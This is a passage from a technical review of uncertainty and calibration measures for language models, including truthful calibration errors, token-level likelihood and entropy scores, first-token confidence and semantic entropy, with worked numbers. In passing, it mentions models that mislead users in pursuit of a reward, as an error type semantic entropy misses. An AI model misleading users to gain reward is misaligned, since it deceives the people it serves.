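With more options or other loadings, the best strategy under DCS is still to put all the probability on the best guess if its chance of being right is above the threshold, and all of it on "I don't know" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues' penalty has the same best strategy for the same threshold. DCS therefore distinguishes Burns's two models only because neither follows this strategy. With a 40% chance of being right, both should have put all their probability on "I don't know".

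Burns says that DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. Burns argues that the answer to a benchmark question, unlike tomorrow's weather, is already settled, so it is meaningless to ask a model how often each option is correct. The aim is trustworthy behavior, which for Burns means abstaining instead of being confidently wrong. This is reasonable for a system that must either answer or abstain. The argument about settled answers is weaker, because the uncertainty lies in the model's knowledge. If a model gives 60% confidence on 100 questions and gets 60 right, its confidence is useful to anyone deciding which answers to check, even though the answers were settled beforehand.

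The choice also limits how developers can use the score. If a model hasn't been trained to maximize DCS, the score can show whether the model expresses doubt by putting probability on wrong answers or on abstention, provided the wording and number of options are comparable. Training a model on DCS would push its probabilities towards 0 and 1, erasing the difference between 60% and 90% confidence.

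### Calibration measures that reward actual probabilities

A proper scoring rule measures more than calibration, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a Brier score well above 0. ECE measures calibration, but forecasters can sometimes get a better ECE by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) introduced the requirement that a calibration measure be *truthful*, meaning that forecasters who know the actual probabilities get the lowest expected error by reporting them. The term describes this incentive, not whether a model's statements are true.

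*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows how ECE fails this requirement. Suppose the probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each one exactly will almost never give the same number twice. If ECE groups forecasts by exact value, it compares each forecast with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the gap is always at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has all the outcomes in one group, and the gap shrinks towards 0 as the group grows. Even a forecaster who always says slightly more than 0.5, and is therefore miscalibrated, can get a better score than the one who reports the exact probabilities.

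Sorting forecasts into wider bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that an honest forecaster's random error grows with the square root of the number of bins. With 100 bins, the error is roughly ten times that of a forecaster who puts every forecast in the same bin.

Hartline and colleagues' solution is the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), which they describe as the first perfectly truthful calibration measure. It works as follows:

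1. Pick a boundary at random between 0 and 1, and split the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each of the two bins, add up the forecasts, subtract the number of events that happened, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

The expected ATB splits into a part that is 0 for honest reports and a part that the forecaster can't influence, as the expected Brier score does. Unlike the Brier score, it approaches 0 for any calibrated forecaster as the number of forecasts grows. The advantage of honesty can be small. For 1,000 events with probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, an honest forecaster has an expected ATB of 0.000241, and one who always reports 0.5 has 0.000250. ATB therefore doesn't replace a measure of discrimination such as AUROC.

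Calibration tests of language models often look only at the confidence in the top answer. Lu and colleagues prove that applying a truthful two-outcome measure to this confidence doesn't make the test truthful. A model can sometimes lower its calibration error by naming an unlikely answer with low confidence, because it is easier to predict that such an answer will be wrong. Adding the model's error rate divided by the number of questions to the measure fixes this, and the correction becomes negligible in large tests.

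Lu and colleagues also tested whether truthful measures give more stable rankings. They measured the calibration of different versions of an image classifier with 5 bins and with 2,000. With the usual calibration error, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed when the number of bins changed. With the truthful measures, the overall trend stayed the same. The test didn't include language models.

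These solutions work when a forecaster makes all the predictions without learning any outcomes along the way. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be perfectly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. For example, a forecaster who has said 50% for a series of coin tosses and seen too many heads can say 50% for later events that are certain not to happen. This brings the frequency of events given a 50% forecast back to one half, even though the later forecasts are false. The paper also shows that a measure can come very close to being truthful if it includes a small amount of squared error, the quantity behind the Brier score. In an ordinary benchmark, a model doesn't learn whether its earlier answers were correct, so the impossibility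 result doesn't apply and developers could use a perfectly truthful measure.

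## Token-level scores: length-normalised likelihood and first-token entropy

Token-level scores need only the model's own answer and its token probabilities, whereas MC1, MC2 and DCS need a list of possible answers with the true ones marked. Most answers have several tokens, so each score has to turn several probabilities into one number.

### Five basic scores

- *Sequence probability* is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities.
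- *Length-normalized likelihood* is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer of L tokens, it is the sequence probability raised to the power 1/L, or exp((ln p₁ + … + ln p_L) / L).
- *Perplexity* is 1 divided by the length-normalized likelihood. It is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and higher if it was less certain.
- *Minimum token probability* is the probability of the least likely token in the answer.
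- *Mean token entropy* is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, averaged over all positions in the answer.

The first four depend only on the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The table compares them on three invented answers.

| Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Length-normalized likelihood | Perplexity | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
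| Twelve at 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| Eleven at 0.99, one at 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.20 |

Sequence probability ranks the three-token answer above the twelve-token answer, whose tokens each have probability 0.9, even though the model was more confident at every step of the longer one. Normalizing for length reverses the order, but the resulting score is no longer the probability of any particular event. A length-normalized likelihood of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model would give that answer 90% of the time, or that the answer has a 90% chance of being true.

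Mean token entropy also depends on the tokens the model could have chosen instead. It measures how unsure the model was at each point, while log-probability measures how unlikely the chosen token was. Suppose a model is about to name the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.05, and three other tokens 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.44 nats whichever token comes next, but the log-probability is −0.11 for "Canberra" and −3.0 for "Sydney".

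### What an average hides

The model gave one token in the table's third answer a probability of only 0.2, but that answer still has a higher length-normalized likelihood than the first. If that token is the requested name or date, the other eleven have little bearing on whether the answer is true.

Long names make this worse, because the start of a name makes the rest predictable. For example, *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) pairs a request for an explanation about Obama with a false answer about Harry Potter. The model's confidence is near zero up to the words "Harry Potter", but close to its maximum from "philosopher" onwards, because the earlier words strongly suggest the rest of the book's title. The paper reports that average confidence tends to rise with the length of the name. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different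 from Conditional Ones* (2025) found a similar pattern in RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with errors marked token by token, where the first token of a false passage was far easier to detect than the ones after it.

The minimum token probability avoids this averaging. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested it on computer code, where a single wrong token can break a program. They had five models solve 1,055 Python problems and ran each program to see whether it worked. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length-normalized likelihood had an AUROC of 0.580 and the minimum had 0.762, but for GPT-4o the minimum did slightly worse (0.705 against 0.729). The highest entropy at any position in the program was more consistent, with an AUROC between 0.766 and 0.797 for all five models. Writing ten more programs and checking how many were equivalent to the first did better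 still (0.826 to 0.867), but took much more computation.

Minimum token probability also has a length bias, because each extra token can lower it but never raise it. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes using the whole distribution of token entropies in an answer. For example, ten tokens with an entropy of 0.2 each have the same mean as nine with 0 and one with 2, but only the second answer contains a token the model was very uncertain about. The paper reports that the shape and tail of the distribution add information beyond the mean. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, its score performed best among those that need only one answer and no access to the model's internals, and was statistically indistinguishable from methods that sample several answers.

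### Weighting tokens by relevance

Averaging can also make a good answer look doubtful, because models are often unsure about wording that doesn't affect the meaning. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers "density of an object" when asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume. Only "density" matters much, but a token such as "of" can account for most of the uncertainty. When they tested the model OPT-13B on a set of conversational questions, tokens with little effect on the meaning contributed most of the total uncertainty.

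Their token-level score, TokenSAR, gives such tokens less weight:

1. Remove one token from the answer, and use a separate sentence-similarity model to measure how much the meaning changes. The larger the change, the more relevant the token.
2. Do this for every token, then divide each relevance by the total so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply each token's −ln p by its relevance, and add up the results.

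Suppose the model gave "of" a probability of 0.2 and the other three words 0.9 each. The length-normalized likelihood is 0.62. If the relevance is 0.70 for "density", 0.20 for "object" and 0.05 for each of the other two words, TokenSAR is 0.18, which corresponds to a weighted likelihood of 0.83. If all four words had equal relevance, the weighted likelihood would equal the length-normalized likelihood.

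Duan and colleagues compared the scores on four chat models and two sets of questions, using five sampled answers per question. TokenSAR, which weights tokens by relevance, had a mean AUROC of 0.678, clearly higher than the length-normalized score (0.644) but barely higher than the score without normalization (0.675). Normalizing lowered the AUROC in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. This may be partly because the researchers judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer, which can itself depend on length.

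Two methods in Kang and colleagues' survey choose the weights differently. MARS gives more weight to tokens that help answer the question, while LARS trains a small model on answers labeled as correct or incorrect. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, MARS had an AUROC of 0.763 and LARS had 0.861. On biographies containing many separate facts, training on labeled answers gave little advantage (0.660 for MARS and 0.677 for LARS).

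### Working with only the top candidates

Calculating the exact entropy at a position requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but companies that offer a model through an API typically return log-probabilities for only a few of the most probable tokens, if they return any. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, report that OpenAI's API returned at most 20 per token at the time. Bouchard and colleagues' tests relied on token probabilities from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models. What companies return can change and can differ between models, so the same data may not be available for newer ones.

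Moslonka and colleagues' *entropy production rate* (EPR) is the mean token entropy computed from only the top K candidates. It leaves out the contribution of all other tokens, which is usually tiny. In 180,000 tokens written by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the median probability outside the top 10 was below 0.0001. Even if this were spread evenly over the rest of the model's 131,072-token vocabulary, it would add only about 0.002 nats. But if 10% of the probability were outside the top 10, spreading it evenly would add 1.4 nats. The error can therefore be large where the model is least certain.

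According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's API and the open-source program vLLM typically calculate the log-probabilities they return before applying the temperature setting. A low temperature then changes which tokens the software picks, but not the log-probability it reports for a given token.

Moslonka and colleagues tested EPR on four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using the top 15 candidates. A second model judged whether the answers were correct, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 95.7% of a sample. EPR had an AUROC of 0.746–0.814 on TriviaQA, but only 0.625–0.682 on WebQuestions, another question set. The researchers also trained a weighted version on labeled TriviaQA answers. It learns a weight for the candidate at each rank, and includes the highest value at any position as well as the average. This raised the AUROC to 0.820–0.858 on TriviaQA and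 0.648–0.732 on WebQuestions.

In a test on one of the models, using more than about 8 to 10 candidates helped little. The limit on API access may therefore matter less than the weaknesses of the score itself. Moslonka and colleagues warn of false alarms when a model is uncertain about style or phrasing, especially at the start of an answer. They also note that entropy may miss false statements that the model learned well in training.

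### First-token confidence

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only one position in the answer. They argue that when a model answers a question such as "Who wrote Hamlet?", its first meaningful token often commits it to a particular name. The score works as follows:

1. Have the model write one answer, always picking the most probable token.
2. Find the first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:".
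3. Take the K most probable candidates for that position, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
4. Calculate their entropy H. The confidence is 1 − H / ln K.

Since ln K is the highest possible entropy for K candidates, the confidence score runs from 0, when all candidates are equally likely, to 1, when one has all the probability. In the "Canberra" example, the five probabilities add up to 1 and their entropy is 0.44, so with K = 5 the score is 1 − 0.44 / 1.61 = 0.73. If the extra tokens have negligible probability, the score would be 1 − 0.44 / 2.30 = 0.81 with K = 10, and 0.90 with K = 100, the value Gabriel and Wang use.

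Values computed with different K are therefore not comparable, so a threshold chosen for one K won't work for another. Dividing by ln K affects calibration but not AUROC.

Rescaling can also hide uncertainty when K is small. Suppose the five probabilities were half as large and the remaining 50% were spread over a thousand other tokens. With K = 5, the confidence would still be 0.73, although the model's uncertainty would be much higher. Using K = 100 reduces this problem, but Moslonka and colleagues reported only 20 candidates for OpenAI's API.

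Gabriel and Wang tested the score on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets, TriviaQA and PopQA, without access to documents. For comparison, they asked the models to state a confidence from 0 to 100. They also sampled ten more answers to each question and counted how many had the same meaning or the same wording as the first. Semantic entropy also groups answers by meaning.

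| Mean AUROC over three models | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence did at least as well as agreement in meaning and required generating only one answer instead of eleven. Its advantage was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. Some of the difference may come from the number of samples, because agreement among ten answers can take only 11 values, which produces many ties, while first-token confidence can take any value between 0 and 1.

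The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. This suggests that, on short factual questions, much of the disagreement between sampled answers is already visible in the first token's probabilities.

But Gabriel and Wang didn't compare their score with the likelihood of the whole answer, so the test doesn't show that the first token is better than an average over all tokens. They tested only small open models on short questions in English. They also used a model from the Qwen family to judge the answers, which could have favored answers from Qwen models.

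Any score based on one token would also miss uncertainty that only appears later in the answer. A model that splits its probability between John Adams and John Quincy Adams may still put nearly all of it on "John". Competing wordings also lower the score, as when the model splits its probability between "USA" and "United States", even if both are correct. The rule for finding the first meaningful token also assumes a short answer. As described, it wouldn't skip the opening words of "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

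Wrong answers tended to be longer, so Gabriel and Wang checked whether their score was just a measure of answer length. On PopQA, the correlation between score and length almost disappeared once they accounted for correctness. On TriviaQA, a weak correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and Mistral. If wrong answers were also longer in Duan and colleagues' tests, this could help explain why normalizing for length lowered the AUROC, because normalization removes length information that helps identify wrong answers.

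### Finding the false parts of a longer text

A biography may contain dozens of facts, of which only a few are false. One score for the whole text doesn't show where the false ones are, but token-level scores can in principle. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built the HalluEntity dataset to test this in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* It consists of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 words and short phrases, which they call entities. GPT-4o labeled each entity using existing fact-checks, and the researchers verified and corrected the labels. About 15% of the entities are false.

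Yeh and colleagues then ran the biographies through 17 other models and averaged the token scores within each entity. These are the results with Llama 3 8B. Precision is the share of flagged entities that are false, and recall is the share of false entities that the score flags. Both are measured at the threshold that best balances them.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
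| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Relevance-weighted (SAR) | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The average biography has 120 entities, of which about 18 are false. At these rates, log-probability would flag about 74 entities, catching 13 of the false ones and raising about 61 false alarms. Its precision would be about 0.18, only slightly better than the 0.15 from flagging entities at random.

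One reason is that names and titles are hard to predict even when they are correct, so log-probability and entropy often give them high uncertainty. Another is that the models were less confident at the beginning of a sentence than towards the end, even though only 9% of the first six words were false, compared with 36% of the last six. This fits the Harry Potter example, in which the earlier words made the later ones predictable.

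Focus, the best of the scores, is designed to address both problems. It counts only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones that depend on them. It would still flag about 31 entities in the average biography to find 12 of the false ones. Many of its false alarms are names, such as "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" in a biography where both were right. SAR missed many false names because its relevance weights work poorly for multi-word names. Removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" from a sentence about Santa Cruz hardly changes the meaning, so neither word gets much weight.

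The choice of score affected the results more than the choice of model, and larger versions of a model were usually less than 0.01 better. However, ChatGPT wrote the biographies, while other models supplied the probabilities. A phrase could have a low probability under Llama because it reflects information that ChatGPT has and Llama lacks, or because the two models write differently. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a model's probabilities identify errors in another model's text than of how well they identify errors in its own.

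### Long reasoning traces

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and neither sequence probability nor its length-normalized form usefully measures the model's confidence in such a text. For example, if a model gives 10 tokens in a 2,000-token trace a probability of 0.3 and the rest 0.99, the sequence probability is about 10⁻¹⁴, but the length-normalized likelihood is 0.984. If it gives 40 tokens a probability of 0.3, the length-normalized likelihood falls only to 0.967.

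*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such averages: length-normalized likelihood, mean token probability and a confidence based on mean entropy. The tests used four sets of math problems and eight open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. All three averages ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, with average AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.738. But almost all the values were high, and the average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.33 and 0.42.

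Li and colleagues calculated these ECE values on repeated subsamples, which probably contained about as many wrong answers as correct ones, so the values don't describe the models' original answers. For example, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.1% of the problems in one set, and its mean token probability had an ECE of 0.453. On the original answers, 100% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of only 0.239. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, an average confidence of 0.95 would give an ECE of 0.45. The test therefore shows that mean token probabilities are close to 1 for both correct and wrong answers, but the error in actual use would depend on how often the model is right.

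An earlier method, UQAC, is designed to avoid this by multiplying the probabilities of only those tokens that seem to have influenced the final answer. Li and colleagues replaced these probabilities with a single constant, so the score depended only on how many tokens the method selected. Calibration generally improved, which suggests that much of UQAC's benefit comes from the number of tokens rather than their probabilities.

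Li and colleagues' own method counts the tokens at which the model and a smaller one from the same family strongly disagree about what comes next. Confidence falls steadily from 0.95 when there are no such tokens to 0.05 when there are ten or more. This lowered the average ECE to 0.13, with an AUROC of 0.753. Combining the count with the mean token probability raised the AUROC to 0.808 and left ECE almost unchanged. Some of the improvement in ECE may come from the scale, because values spread between 0.05 and 0.95 suit a test in which about half the answers are wrong. The method also requires a second model and a separate disagreement threshold for each model family, which the researchers set using 100 practice problems.

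## Entropy over whole answers: semantic entropy and where the entropy lies

Unlike token entropy, entropy over whole answers measures how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question many times. Kadavath and colleagues tested this measure on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They hypothesized that answers vary more when the model makes them up than when it knows them.

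They sampled 200 answers to each question and averaged −ln p over them, where p is the model's probability for the whole answer. Because the model produces likely answers more often than unlikely ones, this average estimates the entropy of the full distribution without listing every possible answer.

On TriviaQA, entropy was lower on average for the questions the largest model got right. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the AUROC fell as the models got larger. The larger models solved harder problems and often wrote many different correct programs for the same problem. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy is not a robust sign of whether a model can answer correctly, especially as models get larger.

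### Semantic entropy step by step

Plain entropy counts every wording as a separate answer, even when two wordings mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed calculating entropy over meanings instead. In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", plain entropy is still 0.94, but the model now puts 0.9 on Paris and 0.1 on London. The entropy over these two meanings, called *semantic entropy*, is 0.33.

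The calculation has four steps:

1. Have the model answer the question several times, usually ten, with a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether one answer entails another, which means that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
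4. Calculate the entropy over the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c.

The second model takes the question as input along with the answers, because "Paris" alone isn't a claim and so can't entail anything. Each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, the grouping was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage.

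*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the method, gives an example of grouping going wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. A looser test would have grouped them, but it could also merge answers whose differences matter.

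### Estimating the entropy from a few samples

Step 3 can't be carried out exactly, because ten samples contain only a few of the strings that express each meaning, so the probabilities of the groups don't add up to 1. Kuhn and colleagues' printed formula also averages −ln p over the groups without weighting them by probability. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 nats, while the entropy is 0.33. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticizes the 2023 version more generally for lacking a proper theoretical basis.

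Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1 and weight each group by its probability. They also replace each answer's probability with its length-normalized likelihood, which they acknowledge has little theoretical justification but worked well in preliminary tests.

Their *discrete* version uses each group's share of the samples as its probability, so it doesn't need token probabilities. If a model answers "Canberra" seven times out of ten, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once, the entropy is 0.80 nats. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well as the one based on token probabilities.

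With M samples, the discrete version can't exceed ln M, which it reaches when every answer has a different meaning. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false output, divides by ln M to get a score between 0 and 1. The score in the "Canberra" example would be 0.80 / 2.30 = 0.35.

This normalization doesn't make scores from different numbers of samples comparable. Suppose a model gives two meanings with equal probability, so its true semantic entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. A small sample often contains more answers with one meaning than the other, which makes the estimate too low on average.

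| Samples | Average estimate (nats) | Average after dividing by ln M |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

As the number of samples grows, the estimate approaches 0.69, but the normalized score keeps falling towards 0. Anyone who sets a threshold on either score should keep the number of samples fixed.

### How well semantic entropy predicts errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy mainly on the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model. Its AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers had an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, so most of the benefit there came from grouping answers by meaning. Counting did much worse on CoQA, at 0.66.

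Raising the sampling temperature made the answers more varied but less accurate, and an intermediate value of 0.5 gave the best AUROC. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and didn't find their results particularly sensitive to the sampling details.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that depend on chance. For example, a model might name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one attempt and a similar but wrong one on the next. Semantic entropy isn't meant to detect errors a model makes consistently because it learned a misconception, reasons badly or misleads users in pursuit of a reward. On TruthfulQA, where misconceptions are common, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

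Their main test covered five question sets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school math. Six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered 400 questions from each set in full sentences, without any source text. For each question, the researchers sampled one answer at a low temperature and asked GPT-4 whether that answer matched the reference answer. They calculated the entropy from ten other answers, which GPT-3.5 had grouped by meaning.

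| Score | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations of model and question set |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), the model's own judgment of its answer | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Grouping the answers by meaning raised the AUROC by about 0.10. The gain probably depends on how many ways an answer can be phrased. These answers averaged about 96 characters. In Gabriel and Wang's tests on short answers, agreement in meaning did barely better than agreement in wording. Semantic entropy was also consistent across model families and sizes, with average AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller for today's much larger models.

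Farquhar and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because they counted every wrong answer as an error to detect, including those the model gave consistently. This is plausible but hard to check, because a test limited to confabulations would need a way to identify them other than variation between answers, which is what the score measures.

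They also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. Sampling each sentence again would not have worked, because the model might write about the person's family one time and their profession the next. Instead, the researchers did the following for each claim:

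1. Have a language model write six questions that the claim could answer.
2. Have GPT-4 answer each question three times.
3. Calculate the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim.
4. Average the entropy over the six questions.

The result separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. However, P(True) was slightly better at choosing which claims to keep once the most doubtful 20% were discarded. Most errors came from questions that did not address the point of the claim. The test included only 45 false claims, all from one model, so it is too small to show how large the advantage is in general.

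### Cheaper estimates

Generating ten extra answers to check one takes a lot of compute. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy from fewer samples. They start with a prior distribution over how probable each meaning is, update it with every sample and calculate the expected entropy.

For example, suppose the answers to a question can have two meanings, and every sampled answer has the same one. The discrete version gives an entropy of 0 after either two or five samples. A Bayesian estimate that starts by treating all splits between the two meanings as equally plausible gives 0.46 nats after two matching samples and 0.35 after five. The Bayesian estimate falls because five matching answers are better evidence of certainty than two.

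Ciosek and colleagues also use the probability of each sampled string. If the model gave one string a probability of 0.95, that string's meaning has a probability of at least 0.95, so the entropy must be low. This makes even a single sample informative. The method can also keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples.

They tested it on three open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters and four question sets. These are the average AUROCs with a fixed number of samples:

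| Estimator | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Discrete | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Rescaled probabilities | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Rescaled probabilities, length-normalized | 0.685 | 0.765 |

The Bayesian estimate had a clear advantage with two samples, but with five it was only 0.016 better than the discrete version. When the number of samples could vary between questions, it needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC. However, it requires string probabilities, as well as some practice questions to estimate how many meanings the answers usually have. The researchers used 200 practice questions for each combination of model and question set.

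Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid repeated sampling once their detector is trained. They first calculate the discrete semantic entropy of many questions, using ten sampled answers to each, and label each question's entropy as high or low. They then train a simple linear classifier (a probe) to predict the label from the model's internal state as it processes the question or finishes an answer. The training doesn't need an answer key, since the labels come from the model's own answers. The trained probe adds almost no computation and can estimate the entropy before the model has written anything.

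Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on five models and four question sets. On new kinds of questions, the probes predicted errors better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct, but not as well as methods that sample several answers. Probes also require access to the model's internal state, which users of most commercial models don't have.

Cherif's tests suggest that semantic entropy can be less reliable with very small models. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 50 questions from each of three question sets, and Cherif calculated the discrete version from five samples. Overall, correct answers had slightly higher entropy than wrong ones. Cherif attributes this to the models repeating common misconceptions when they were wrong but framing their answers in varied ways when they were right. However, different phrasings of the same claim don't raise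 the entropy if they are grouped correctly, so either the correct answers made different claims or the grouping model failed to match them.

Cherif then reversed the score for all four models, which made it worse for the largest one, Qwen2.5-3B. Its AUROC on the TruthfulQA questions was 0.307 after the reversal, so it would have been 0.693 in the original direction. The sample is also very small. About 93% of the answers to these questions were wrong, leaving only about 14 correct ones across all four models.

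### True and false answers contribute separately

Kadavath and colleagues' result on HumanEval suggests asking where the entropy comes from. A model can be uncertain because it doesn't know the answer or because it knows several good ones. If a grader or an answer key marks which answers are true, the total entropy splits into three parts:

H = H(m) + m × H(true) + (1 − m) × H(false)

In this formula, m is the total probability of the true answers. H(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be true. H(true) is the entropy among the true answers after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and H(false) is the same for the false ones.

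Suppose a model gives two true wordings a probability of 0.4 each and two false wordings 0.1 each. The second row of the table swaps the labels, so the two likely wordings are false.

| | m | True or false: H(m) | Among true answers: m × H(true) | Among false answers: (1 − m) × H(false) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely answers true | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 1.19 |
| Likely answers false | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 1.19 |

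The total is the same in both rows, although the first model would answer truthfully four times as often as the second.

Grouping by meaning doesn't solve this problem. If the two true wordings mean the same thing and so do the two false ones, grouping removes the entropy within each pair and leaves H(m). H(m) is 0.50 in both rows, because H(0.8) = H(0.2).

Grouping answers by meaning also doesn't remove the entropy among true answers with different meanings. "Name a celebrated civil rights leader", a question in one of Kadavath and colleagues' prompts, has many correct answers, and a model that knows more of them could have a higher semantic entropy. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* classifies semantic entropy as *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from variation in the data rather than missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate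 the two kinds of uncertainty.

The formula also explains why semantic entropy works fairly well on trivia. Most trivia questions have only one true meaning, so H(true) is 0 after grouping. If errors are scattered over several false meanings, the total entropy is low when m is high and rises as m falls. With one true meaning and four equally likely false ones, the entropy is 0.46 nats at m = 0.9 and 1.61 at m = 0.2. But if all the errors have the same meaning, the entropy is 0.33 nats at both m = 0.9 and m = 0.1.

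On programming problems, most of the entropy can come from differences among correct answers. Suppose a strong model spreads 95% of its probability evenly over 20 correct programs and puts 5% on one wrong program. Its entropy is 3.04 nats. A weak model that puts 20% on one correct program and spreads the rest evenly over four wrong ones has an entropy of 1.61 nats, so plain entropy would rank the weak model as more certain. If the 20 correct programs all do the same thing, grouping equivalent programs lowers the strong model's entropy to 0.20 nats. This may be why Bouchard and colleagues, who grouped programs this way, got better results than with token-level scores.

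Model size also complicates comparisons of average entropy between models, because larger models tend to have both lower entropy and higher accuracy. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.80 between an entropy measure and accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test across eight models. Models with lower entropy were generally more accurate, but controlling for model size weakened the correlation to −0.29, which was no longer statistically significant. Eight models are too few to tell whether entropy adds anything to what size already predicts.

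### Measures of diversity among good answers

Some published measures come close to calculating entropy only over highly rated answers, though they differ in who or what does the rating. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) uses correctness labels. It samples several responses to each question, splits them into correct and incorrect ones, and calculates the *Vendi score* of each set. This score estimates how many distinct kinds of response a set contains:

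1. Measure the similarity of every pair of responses and put the results in a matrix.
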